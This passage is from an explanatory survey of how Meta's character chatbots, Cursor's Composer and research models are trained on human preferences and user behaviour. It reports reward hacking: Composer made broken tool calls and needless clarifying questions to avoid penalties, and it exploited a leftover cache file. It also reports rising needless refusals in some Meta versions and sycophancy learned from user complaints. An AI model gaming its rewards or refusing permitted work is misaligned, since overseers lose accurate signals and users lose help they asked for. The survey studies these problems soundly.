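| V5 | 52.0% | 14 | 44.1% | −41 |
| V6 | 51.3% | 9 | 44.5% | −38 |
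| V7 | 52.5% | 17 | 46.2% | −26 |

From V3 to V7, the model gained 63 Elo points relative to GPT-4o. Four equal steps would each need a 52.3% win rate over the previous version to produce that gain. The four measured win rates average only 51.5%, which implies a total gain of about 42 points, two thirds of the gain relative to GPT-4o.

Part of the discrepancy comes from starting at V3, which did worse against GPT-4o than any other version. A low score tends to be partly bad luck, so starting from one exaggerates progress. Starting from V2, the gain against GPT-4o is 55 points, much closer to the 44-point total of the five steps.

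The rest could easily be noise. The researchers don't give the number of comparisons, but suppose each win rate came from 1,000 independent ones. The four-step total of 42 points would then have a margin of error of about 43, and the 63-point gain measured against GPT-4o would have a margin of about 31. The steps alone couldn't quite rule out no progress at all, but the comparison with GPT-4o could. The four-step total has the wider margin because it combines the errors from four win rates, while the gain against GPT-4o combines only two.

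The results are consistent with small steps adding up roughly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, and they suggest real progress rather than none. They don't establish whether preferences were perfectly consistent. A direct comparison between V7 and V3 would have been a better test, but the paper doesn't report one. The formula predicts that V7 would win 56% of the time based on the individual steps, and 59% based on the GPT-4o results.

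The reward model estimated much larger gains than human annotators did. For V4 to V7, it gave each new version a win rate of 56% to 58% over the last. Together, these win rates amount to a gain of about 194 Elo points, more than four times what the annotators' choices imply. Anthropic's reward model had also overestimated progress.

A model can win a human comparison and still get worse in other ways, as V5 did. Annotators preferred it to V4, and it gained more on GPT-4o than any other version. Yet needless refusals on internal traffic rose from 17% to 29%, violations of the character's instructions rose from 17.9% to 22.2%, and the score on a programming test fell by ten points. Later versions fixed these problems, but refusals didn't return to V4's level until V10. The corrections depended on people tracking these faults separately, although the researchers describe the process as self-correcting.

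### Eight versions in front of the public

After launch, Meta relied on A/B tests and reward-model win rates and stopped reporting human win rates. The table gives each lift with its approximate 95% margin. The last two columns show the pointwise reward model's results on the two kinds of traffic.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate, user traffic | Reward-model win rate, internal traffic |
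|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

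Six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, and four of them (V10, V11, V13 and V14) made statistically significant gains on both. The researchers write that seven improved both, but that count holds only for each measure taken alone, because V8 lost some breadth and V12 lost depth. The record is still strong, and V11 and V14 were clear successes.

Multiplying the lifts together implies that V15 has about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth than the version before V8. Meta could have measured this directly by keeping a small group of users on an old version for nine months, but it reports no such group. A lift measured in the first week may also fade as the novelty wears off. The researchers say that model updates don't account for all of the growth in engagement over the period.

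Some of the growth also came from adding pictures. In V9, characters began sending them on request, and in a separate A/B test this raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, equal to V9's entire gain. In V10, characters began sending pictures unprompted, and the researchers mainly credit this for that version's 2.1% gain. Preference training may therefore have added little to breadth in these two versions.

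### V12 and the 65% ceiling

V12 beat V11 in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on user traffic, the highest figure in the series, but in only 43.7% on internal traffic. Live engagement depth fell, and an influx of light users can't explain the decline because breadth was flat.

The researchers concluded that V12 had overfitted. Reinforcement learning had pushed it toward answers that the reward model overrated on conversations like those in its user-traffic training data, and the apparent improvement did not carry over to other conversations. The internal traffic provided a separate check, as Anthropic's second reward model had.

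After V12, the team capped reward-model win rates at 65%, with 60% as the ideal. It also treats a wide gap between user and internal traffic as a warning. The cap makes sense because a very high win rate partly reflects how far training has moved the chat model. If reward scores rise with the square root of the KL divergence, as they did for Anthropic, and follow a bell curve, going from a 65% win rate to 70.7% takes about twice the divergence. The extra divergence leads to answers unlike any that annotators have judged.

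The evidence for the exact figure of 65% is weak. According to the researchers, V13 to V15 stayed within the limit, but they also report a pointwise win rate of 68.1% on user traffic for V14, which had the largest gain in breadth of any version. V11 also exceeded 65% and did very well. If Meta had applied the ceiling strictly to this measure, it would have rejected two of its best versions along with its worst.

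V12 stands out more clearly in the gap between the two kinds of traffic, which was 27 points for V12, 11 for V14 and less than 6 for every other version. Internal win rates alone also showed a pattern, as the three versions with the lowest rates (V8, V12 and V15) were the only three without a significant gain in breadth. If the two were unrelated, this match would happen by chance once in 56 times. But people who search a table after the fact often find some pattern, so this one needs testing on later versions.

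### Fresh prompts and a different algorithm

Anthropic had shown that newer comparisons produce a better assistant, but its judges were crowdworkers. Meta tested a similar idea on live users. The team trained two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. The newer prompts raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6% compared with the older ones. The gain in depth is nearly as large as V14's improvement over its predecessor.

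The test shows that fresh prompts help, but it doesn't separate two possible reasons why they matter this much. One is that each prompt includes the chatbot's own earlier answers. If an old version wrote them, the new model practises continuing conversations that it would not have produced, and it gets no practice at recovering from its own habits. The other is that users may have chatted about different topics or with different characters a few months earlier.

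Another A/B test compared GRPO with online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to pairs of answers the model has just written. GRPO raised breadth by 1.52%, probably because it uses the score of every answer in a group, whereas DPO uses only which of two answers was better. The researchers give no margin of error for this test or the test of fresh prompts. They say that other choices in the cycle can matter more than the algorithm, and the much larger effect of fresh prompts on depth supports this.

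### Reward models that go out of date

Fresh data matter even more for the reward models. Their accuracy on live chats fell close to chance on later batches, but retraining restored it. November's reward model picked the preferred answer in 54.6% of December's comparisons. After the team added the December batch to its training data, accuracy on that batch rose to 66.9%, with no loss on earlier batches.

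This limits what a reward-model win rate can prove about a new version. If the new version's live conversations differ from earlier ones as much as successive batches did, the reward model will be barely more accurate than chance on them. Averaging over thousands of prompts reduces random errors but not shared biases, such as a tendency to give higher scores to phrases the newest version uses often.

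Low accuracy can also come from the annotators. Meta had three people judge each pair in a sample of user traffic and compared reward models trained on different versions of the labels. The pointwise model matched 70.9% of the unanimous verdicts in the test set when trained only on pairs with unanimous verdicts, and 71.0% when trained on one randomly chosen verdict per pair. Disagreement in the training data therefore did not lower accuracy, presumably because individual annotators' errors cancelled out.

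Testing, though, required verdicts that annotators agreed on. Training on single verdicts raised the reward model's accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2% when it was tested against one random verdict per pair, so it appeared to have learned almost nothing. The same training raised its accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0% when the test used unanimous verdicts. If annotators split two to one, a random verdict is the minority's a third of the time, so even a model that always predicts the majority verdict scores 67% on those pairs. A company with a limited budget is therefore better off buying one verdict per pair for training and several for testing. The researchers caution that this may not apply to factual tasks, where consensus could matter in training too.

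### Emojis without a reward for emojis

A chatbot can come to use more emojis during training even when the reward model cannot favour them directly. Developers usually blame the reward model for excess emojis, so Meta's researchers tested this by removing all emojis from answers before scoring them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps.

They conclude that the chat model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. This is plausible because the emojis remained in the history. But the reward model may also have given higher scores to cheerful wording, which tends to come with emojis. Removing emojis from the history as well would have shown which cause mattered more. The team cleans up the prompts before training and monitors habits such as emoji use and list-making at every stage.

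The team fixed other faults separately. The characters overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown", so the team used a program to remove them from the training data, which cut repetitive phrases by 60% in live traffic. The characters also answered Hindi speakers in English, partly because the reward model scored English answers to Hindi prompts too highly. The team added preference pairs to correct this bias, along with examples of the failures, and these errors fell from 75% to 1.5% on a deliberately hard test set.

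### Why user signals stayed out of reinforcement learning

Unlike the team that trained Meta AI on predicted hearts, the team behind the characters decided against using any user signal as a reward in reinforcement learning, although it had built models of several, including hearts. It gives four reasons:

- Users often ignore a useful question that clarifies what they want and then give a thumbs-up to the final answer. A model of thumbs-ups therefore favours long answers over clarifying questions.
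- Thumbs-ups cluster at friendly endings, as hearts did for Meta AI, so the model favours flattery and farewells.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and image requests. A model can predict reactions by recognising the activity without judging the answer.
- Users who are already pleased or annoyed react accordingly, so the model gives too much weight to the mood of earlier turns.

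All four arise because a reaction concerns a whole conversation, or at least several turns, but the training treats it as a judgment of one answer.

Meta did use two models of user behavior to help rank answers for rejection sampling. One predicted thumbs-ups, and the other predicted whether the user would write again within ten minutes. Rejection sampling leaves much less room for exploiting the models' errors than thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. Meta did not use the heart signal for this ranking.

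The two signal models' scores largely agreed with the preference reward model's and trended upward from V7 to V12. They evidently gave no clear warning of V12's failure, so a model that predicts users' reactions needs checking again once training begins to optimize its score or a closely related one.

Engagement still shapes the characters. Annotators choose the more engaging answer, and A/B tests of engagement help decide which versions and training methods are kept. Leaving user signals out of the reward prevents a fast, crude form of optimisation for engagement, but each new version is still selected partly for engagement, which has a slower effect.

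### What the characters lost

The table compares the characters with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Meta uses as its baseline. V7 was the launch version, and V14 is the last with published benchmark scores.

| Benchmark | Llama 3 70B | V7 | V14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 86.0 | 66.6 | 55.8 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 80.5 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
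| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 83.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 |

By V14, the characters had recovered their broad knowledge and about half of their loss in mathematics. Their score on MBPP, a programming test, kept falling, and the version with the largest gain in breadth had lost 30 points on it. The score on HumanEval, which tests a similar skill, barely changed, so part of the MBPP loss may come from the form of the answers rather than an inability to program.

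People rarely ask a fictional character for Python code, so these losses probably mattered little to users. But they show that a live A/B test doesn't measure skills its users seldom need. The human comparisons used for Llama 2-Chat had the same limitation and missed a loss of rhyming. To limit such losses, Meta included Llama 3.1's own training data when training every version, and this seems to have been enough for most benchmarks.

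The characters also became better at following their instructions. In chats where testers mildly provoked the character, violations, as judged by a language model, fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8. Needless refusals of users' requests also fell, from 48.8% in V9 to 20.4% in V15.

### Engagement and welfare

People can spend more time on something without being better off. The researchers name well-being as one purpose of the service, but Meta published no measure of whether the characters' users were happier, less lonely or more satisfied with their lives.

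In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford University describes AI companionship as a distorted relationship with a persona that has no needs of its own. He argues that protecting children through age limits isn't enough, because anyone who is lonely may be vulnerable.

Engagement depth is a worrying target from this point of view because it is an average that a few heavy users can dominate. If 5% of active users send half of all messages, and a new version leads them to send 20% more while everyone else sends the same number, depth rises by 10%. Several studies have therefore examined how heavy use affects people.

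One was the month-long ChatGPT trial mentioned earlier, in which the heaviest users fared worst. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, found that this held even after they accounted for how lonely and sociable each participant was at the start. But they randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and conversation, not the time people spent chatting.

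The closest match to Meta's characters is Character.AI, where users also chat with invented personas. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 of its users and reached only 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it intensively tended to continue, and those who did had slightly lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The estimated effects through continued use were only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, and the study can't rule out that people turned to chatbots because they had fewer friends to see.

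How people use a chatbot may matter as much to their well-being as how often they use it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier survey of Character.AI users, found that more intensive use overall was associated with higher well-being. But people who used the characters for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively. An engagement metric can't distinguish this group because it combines everyone's use.

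A randomised experiment provides more direct evidence on Meta's method. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, the model Meta built its characters on. They adjusted the network's internal activity so that the versions' replies ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to chat with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

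In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to four points. But over the month, people became sadder about parting from the chatbot. This sadness grew faster among those with a relationship-seeking version, who were also more interested in having AI companions in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern known from research on addiction. They found that 23% of participants showed this pattern. Compared with the colder versions, relationship-seeking versions caused about one extra case for every 23 people.

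A seven-day A/B test is poorly suited to detecting such a pattern, because it captures much of the early appeal and counts a return visit the same whether a person comes back out of enjoyment or attachment. Meta's test users often knew the characters already, so the novelty may have been smaller than in the British trial.

Meta could fairly reply that trials have found little harm to the average user. In the same trial, relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after a month. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games, and found no significant overall difference in social health or relationships. People also read novels and watch television without becoming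 measurably healthier, and this isn't considered a failure. On this view, a character that people choose to return to gives them something they value. The falling rates of broken personas and needless refusals also suggest that part of the rise in engagement came from better characters.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that engaging chatbots harm most people. It is weaker as a defence of maximising engagement, because participants in these trials chatted for only a few minutes a day, so the trials provide little evidence about people who chat for hours. Even if there is no harm on average, a few people could be harmed while others benefit.

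Chatbot use may also have a drawback that no comparison between two chatbots can reveal. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and led people to meet others more often. The effect on loneliness was still visible in a survey two weeks later. Some participants said they had asked friends, family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

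That experiment doesn't prove the critics right either. The break had no significant effect on mood or broader well-being, and people who normally used AI for longer each day benefited no more than others. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than companionship, and they knew they were giving it up, which may have affected their answers.

Meta is better placed than any of these researchers to find out whether higher engagement helps or harms its users, because it already assigns people to versions at random. It could keep two groups on different versions for several months and then survey them about loneliness and well-being. About 6,300 completed surveys in each group, a small number for a service with millions of users, would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. A larger sample would let it check the heaviest users separately,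 provided it identified them by how much they used the chatbots before the test began.

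## Cursor's Composer and mined conversations: learning from what users do and say next

Meta's character team kept user signals out of reinforcement learning because a thumbs-up or a quick reply reveals too little about the answer before it. Most users never rate an answer, but nearly all of them do something after reading it. A programmer keeps the suggested code or deletes it, and someone in a chat often types another message. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its models on what programmers do next. Several research groups have used public collections of chat logs to train models on users' follow-up messages.

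### Rewards for accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor first used this approach to train Tab, its autocomplete system, which predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer either presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or ignores it and keeps typing. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor collects a huge amount of feedback without asking for it.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

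0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A model that maximises this reward shows a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Developers can choose any other threshold t by setting the reward to 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number accepted also matters, because a model can raise its acceptance rate by showing only the most obvious suggestions. That total barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. If programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

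The training method is a policy gradient, which PPO and GRPO also use. It adjusts the model in the direction

E[R · ∇ ln π(action | situation)]

where R is the reward and ∇ marks the change in the model's weights that raises ln π fastest. The average runs over actions that the current model takes. If the old version almost never suggested deleting a function and the new one often does, records of the old version can't show whether programmers want that. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users before calculating the next update. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

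### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's conversational assistant. A programmer describes a task in words, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code. Most of its training takes place in simulation. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model works on coding tasks in close copies of real sessions and receives rewards for correct, concise solutions.

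A simulation can reproduce the computer well, but it's much harder to reproduce the person who gives the instructions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, therefore describe a second kind of training, which uses real users. In March 2026 the cycle worked as follows:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
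3. It calculates from the rewards how to change the model's weights, and updates them.
4. It tests the new version for serious losses on a set of benchmarks, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to people who let Cursor choose their model automatically.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Meta needed a week for each batch of comparisons for Llama 2-Chat.

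This speed keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Suppose users of one version respond better when its explanations are shorter. A single update shortens them a little, and the next round shows whether users still find them too long. If Cursor made ten updates from the same records, the model would keep shortening them long after users had stopped wanting that. Jackson and colleagues cite this kind of over-optimisation as a reason to avoid old data. The signal is noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch.

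### Small gains in a live test

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, real-time training made three measures better:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Cursor gives no margins of error, starting rates or numbers of users, and it doesn't say how many updates separated the two versions. If 10% of answers originally drew a dissatisfied follow-up, a 3.13% reduction would bring this down to 9.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an experiment would need roughly 140,000 independent answers per version, which Cursor can easily collect.

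It's much harder to show that each release is an improvement. If the gain built up evenly over ten releases, detecting the gain from one release would take about 14 million answers per version. The benchmarks Cursor runs before each release can reveal a large loss, but they can't confirm a gain this small. They could also miss a slow decline unless Cursor compared new versions with a much older one.

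The three measures may also be connected. Faster answers could make users less annoyed, so some of the fall in complaints may not come from better code. A programmer may also keep an edit without reading it closely. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, which is too soon to reveal a bug that appears the following week. They expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as assistants take on longer tasks, because users will then judge finished work.

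Even so, whether code stays in place is probably a more reliable signal than a heart or a thumbs-up, because a programmer may enjoy a flattering explanation even when the function is broken.

### Two ways to escape a penalty

Composer learned to exploit two gaps in its rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

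Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt has an expected reward of −0.6, while a broken call effectively earns 0 because it is dropped from the data. Training lowered the probability of failed attempts but not of broken calls, so broken calls became relatively more common. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and treating them as failures.

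The second gap was harder to spot because the behaviour it encouraged is often right. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward ever made another question score worse than an edit. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward until the rate was stable, though they haven't published the new formula.

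By contrast, Meta's assistant, trained on heart reactions, came to ask too few questions. In both cases, the training reward gave the model the wrong incentive for asking questions.

Tab also gets a reward of zero for suggesting nothing, which is appropriate because the programmer hasn't asked it for anything and loses little without a suggestion. But zero is too generous a reward for Composer when it avoids a task, because the user asked for it.

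Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also easier to catch, because people with work to do will object. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That condition is hard to meet, and it failed in both of these cases. The needless questions may well have irritated users, but the reward didn't reflect this, and the engineers found the problem by watching a separate number.

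Simulated training has similar problems. Composer 2 started writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, and Cursor responds to such habits with extra rewards for good behaviour. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted function. The model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out part of the answer.

### Finding complaints in chat logs

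Cursor can see whether a programmer keeps an edit, but in ordinary conversation the best available evidence is usually the user's next message. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched for such evidence in the 148,715 multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models.

GPT-4 checked every message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as pointing out an error or asking for a revision. It found dissatisfaction in 9% of the conversations and satisfaction in 4%. Its labels agreed moderately well with those of human experts, about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

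A complaint identifies a bad answer but doesn't supply the good one needed to complete a preference pair. The researchers used the bad answer as the rejected one. GPT-4 then summarised what the user wanted, for example "concise and direct answers", and wrote the preferred answer with that summary in its instructions. This produced 20,281 pairs. In another version, the model being trained wrote both answers, one with the summary in its instructions and one without.

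The length-adjusted win rate of Microsoft's small model Phi 3 on the AlpacaEval 2 test rose from 24.3% to 34.9% after SFT and DPO on the GPT-4 pairs. But a version trained on 20,000 pairs that GPT-4 had written and judged without user feedback reached 32.5%, so most of the gain may have come from imitating GPT-4. For Qwen 2, training on the pairs without user feedback gave a slightly better result, 40.6% against 39.4%.

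### How one complaint can mislead

Suppose a user asks when to plant tomatoes outdoors, and the assistant recommends mid-May, after the last frost. The user replies, "That's far too late. Everyone here plants in March." Under WildFeedback, the mid-May answer becomes the rejected one. GPT-4 identifies the user's preference for an earlier date and generates a preferred answer that recommends March. The query in the pair is the original question, without the complaint.

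If the user lives somewhere warm, March is good advice. But the question didn't mention a place, so the model learns to recommend March to everyone who asks. The model would have done better to ask where the user lives or explain how the date depends on the climate.

If the user lives somewhere cold and is wrong, training on the pair teaches the model to agree with a mistake. User ratings can encourage the same sycophancy, but here it comes from a complaint instead of praise.

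Even if the complaint is fair, GPT-4's answer may differ in other ways, such as suggesting varieties and explaining how to protect seedlings. DPO raises the probability of the whole answer, so the model may learn to write longer answers while learning little about planting dates.

Users who were happy with mid-May probably wrote nothing about it, and neither did those who gave up and left. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users are about twice as likely to write feedback when dissatisfied, and that a dataset of complaints may represent only a minority.

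Users often give feedback that applies only to them. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a language model to classify whether each complaint in a set of real conversations should apply to everyone with the same question. The model classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone. A person reviewed a sample of these classifications and found 86% correct. One of the paper's examples of feedback specific to one user is a request for a pasta recipe, followed by a message that it should be vegan.

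### Two studies with different conclusions

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, reported large gains from this kind of data. They classified the messages in WildChat and found that 26.5% were retries of a request that included some feedback, such as "Could you provide more details?" Only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83% of user messages.

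The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, rewrite its answers using this feedback, then trained it with DPO to prefer each rewrite to the original. They also summarised each user's past conversations as a "persona" and included it in the training. Ten people each judged 50 turns and preferred the trained model to the original Llama in 72.6% of comparisons. In a second method, a reward model used the persona, but no follow-up messages, to pick the best and worst of 64 answers to each query. The resulting model won 74.0% of comparisons.

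Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, were less optimistic. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite answers that users had complained about, once using the complaint and once from the question alone. They then used the rewrites for SFT on two older models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B.

The control without feedback is essential because a second attempt can be better for reasons unrelated to the user. Jin and colleagues also ran this kind of control. The table compares the two studies, using Liu and colleagues' WildChat results.

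| Test | Before training | Rewrites without feedback | Rewrites with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin: UserEval | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| Jin: AlpacaEval 2 | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Liu: MT-Bench, Vicuna | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Liu: MT-Bench, Mistral | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Liu: WildBench, Vicuna | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Liu: WildBench, Mistral | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

UserEval is the percentage of real WildChat turns on which an AI judge, simulating the user, preferred the model's answer to ChatGPT's original. MT-Bench has 80 short, hand-written questions, and WildBench has longer and harder ones from real users.

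The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, rewriting without feedback accounts for about 70% of the gain on UserEval and nearly all of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. Feedback adds 5.7 points on UserEval, which takes the user's history into account, and half a point on AlpacaEval 2, which doesn't. So in both studies, feedback helps on some tests and not on others. They clearly conflict on WildBench, where using the feedback hurt performance considerably.

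### Why the results differ

Liu and colleagues suggest that the lower scores may be due to WildBench's requests, which are detailed and explicit. A model that has learned to guess what users leave unsaid may follow explicit instructions less closely.

Jin and colleagues trained the model on both the original answers and the rewrites, and found that this worked better than SFT on the rewrites alone, the method Liu and colleagues used. Jin and colleagues' rewriter was the same small model that had written the original answers. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which is much stronger than the models whose answers it replaced, so it could often fix a fault without a hint.

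Filtering probably made the biggest difference. Jin and colleagues used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored lower than the original, along with other low-quality data. Without this step, the gain from training on feedback shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5 on their user-based test. But filtering also means that a complaint affects training only if the reward model scores the rewrite at least as high as the original. This may discard useful feedback when users have knowledge that the reward model lacks.

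Researchers disagree on what counts as feedback. Excluding opening messages, Jin and colleagues found feedback in about 38% of users' messages in WildChat. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found it in about 92%. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 18%, with 17% negative and 1% positive. The samples differ, but such a wide gap must come largely from the definitions. Automatic labelling adds more errors. In fully annotated conversations, Liu and colleagues' prompt correctly sorted only 55% of messages into positive, negative and no feedback.

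### Can the judges see the improvement?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer another explanation, that the feedback worked but the AI judges missed the improvement. They planted four kinds of error in good answers to 500 difficult queries, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. Two models then tried to improve the resulting 2,000 faulty answers, with and without feedback describing the error. They also ran the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

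| Share of faults fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3 8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3 8B | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped even when it only indicated that something was wrong. On a sample of the planted errors, such feedback raised Gemini's rate by about 3 points and Qwen's by about 10.

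Yet when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared Gemini 3 Flash's two attempts at the planted errors, it preferred the one written without feedback 38% of the time and the one written with feedback 27% of the time, with the rest ties. In cases where only the attempt written with feedback fixed the error, the judge picked that attempt 55% of the time. For Qwen's attempts, the figure was 81%, probably because errors that a small model can't fix are easier for a strong judge to see. A judge is least useful on errors that similar models can't find themselves, which are also the errors where a user's feedback helps most.

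The earlier studies show signs of the same problem. Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare rewrites, made with and without user feedback, of answers from another collection of chats. The rewrites that used feedback won only 19% of comparisons when the reward model was given the original question alone, and 48% when it was also given the user's complaint.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker. The researchers judged whether an answer had fixed the fault by asking an AI model whether it addressed the user's feedback. A rewrite based on that feedback is bound to do well on this test, even if the user was wrong. The model's judgments agreed closely with people's on the planted errors but poorly on real complaints. The experiment does show that a low score from an AI judge is poor evidence that feedback is useless, but it involved no training, so it doesn't show that a chat model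 would learn the right lesson from these corrections.

### Training without a second answer

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid writing a preferred answer altogether. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each token in the answer it had already given. The advantage of a token is

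A = ln π(token | conversation, next message) − ln π(token | conversation)

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and asks for only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the comma after YES has a probability of 0.6 at first and 0.06 once the model has seen the complaint. Its advantage is ln(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, so training makes the model less likely to continue after YES. An unrelated message barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it. Nobody therefore has to sort the messages first.

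The researchers trained on 14,000 of WildFeedback's conversations. Qwen3 8B improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on all five measures they report. The smaller Qwen3 4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on difficult technical prompts. The data were off-policy because ChatGPT models had written the answers in these logs. A company that trained on its own model's conversations might do better.

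Composer 2.5's training uses almost the same calculation, with hints in place of users' messages. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a reminder that lists the available tools and trains the model toward the probabilities it gives when the reminder is in its context. A hint at the right point can show which of several hundred steps went wrong, which is hard to tell from a single reward for the whole session.

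Neither version protects against a bad hint. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the satisfaction of the user who is chatting. If the tomato grower is wrong about March and the model tends to give in when challenged, the complaint will make the mid-May answer look worse, and training will make the model less likely to give that answer.

### Consent and false feedback

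People who press a thumbs-up know that they are giving feedback, but those who delete a line of code or rephrase a question may not realise that they are training a model. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access to ChatGPT models, but Liu and colleagues warn that training on people's dialogues could still leak private information. In its two accounts of training on live users, Cursor does not discuss consent or explain whose interactions it includes.

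The short cycle makes consent more pressing, because a user's reaction can affect the model that other people use later the same day. Ownership can also change after people have agreed to share their data. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had acquired it, and Ehsan (2026) reported on 1 December that SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build. Before the sale was complete, Cursor said it was training a much larger model with SpaceX's AI business, using "our combined data and training techniques", but didn't say whether the data included users' interactions.

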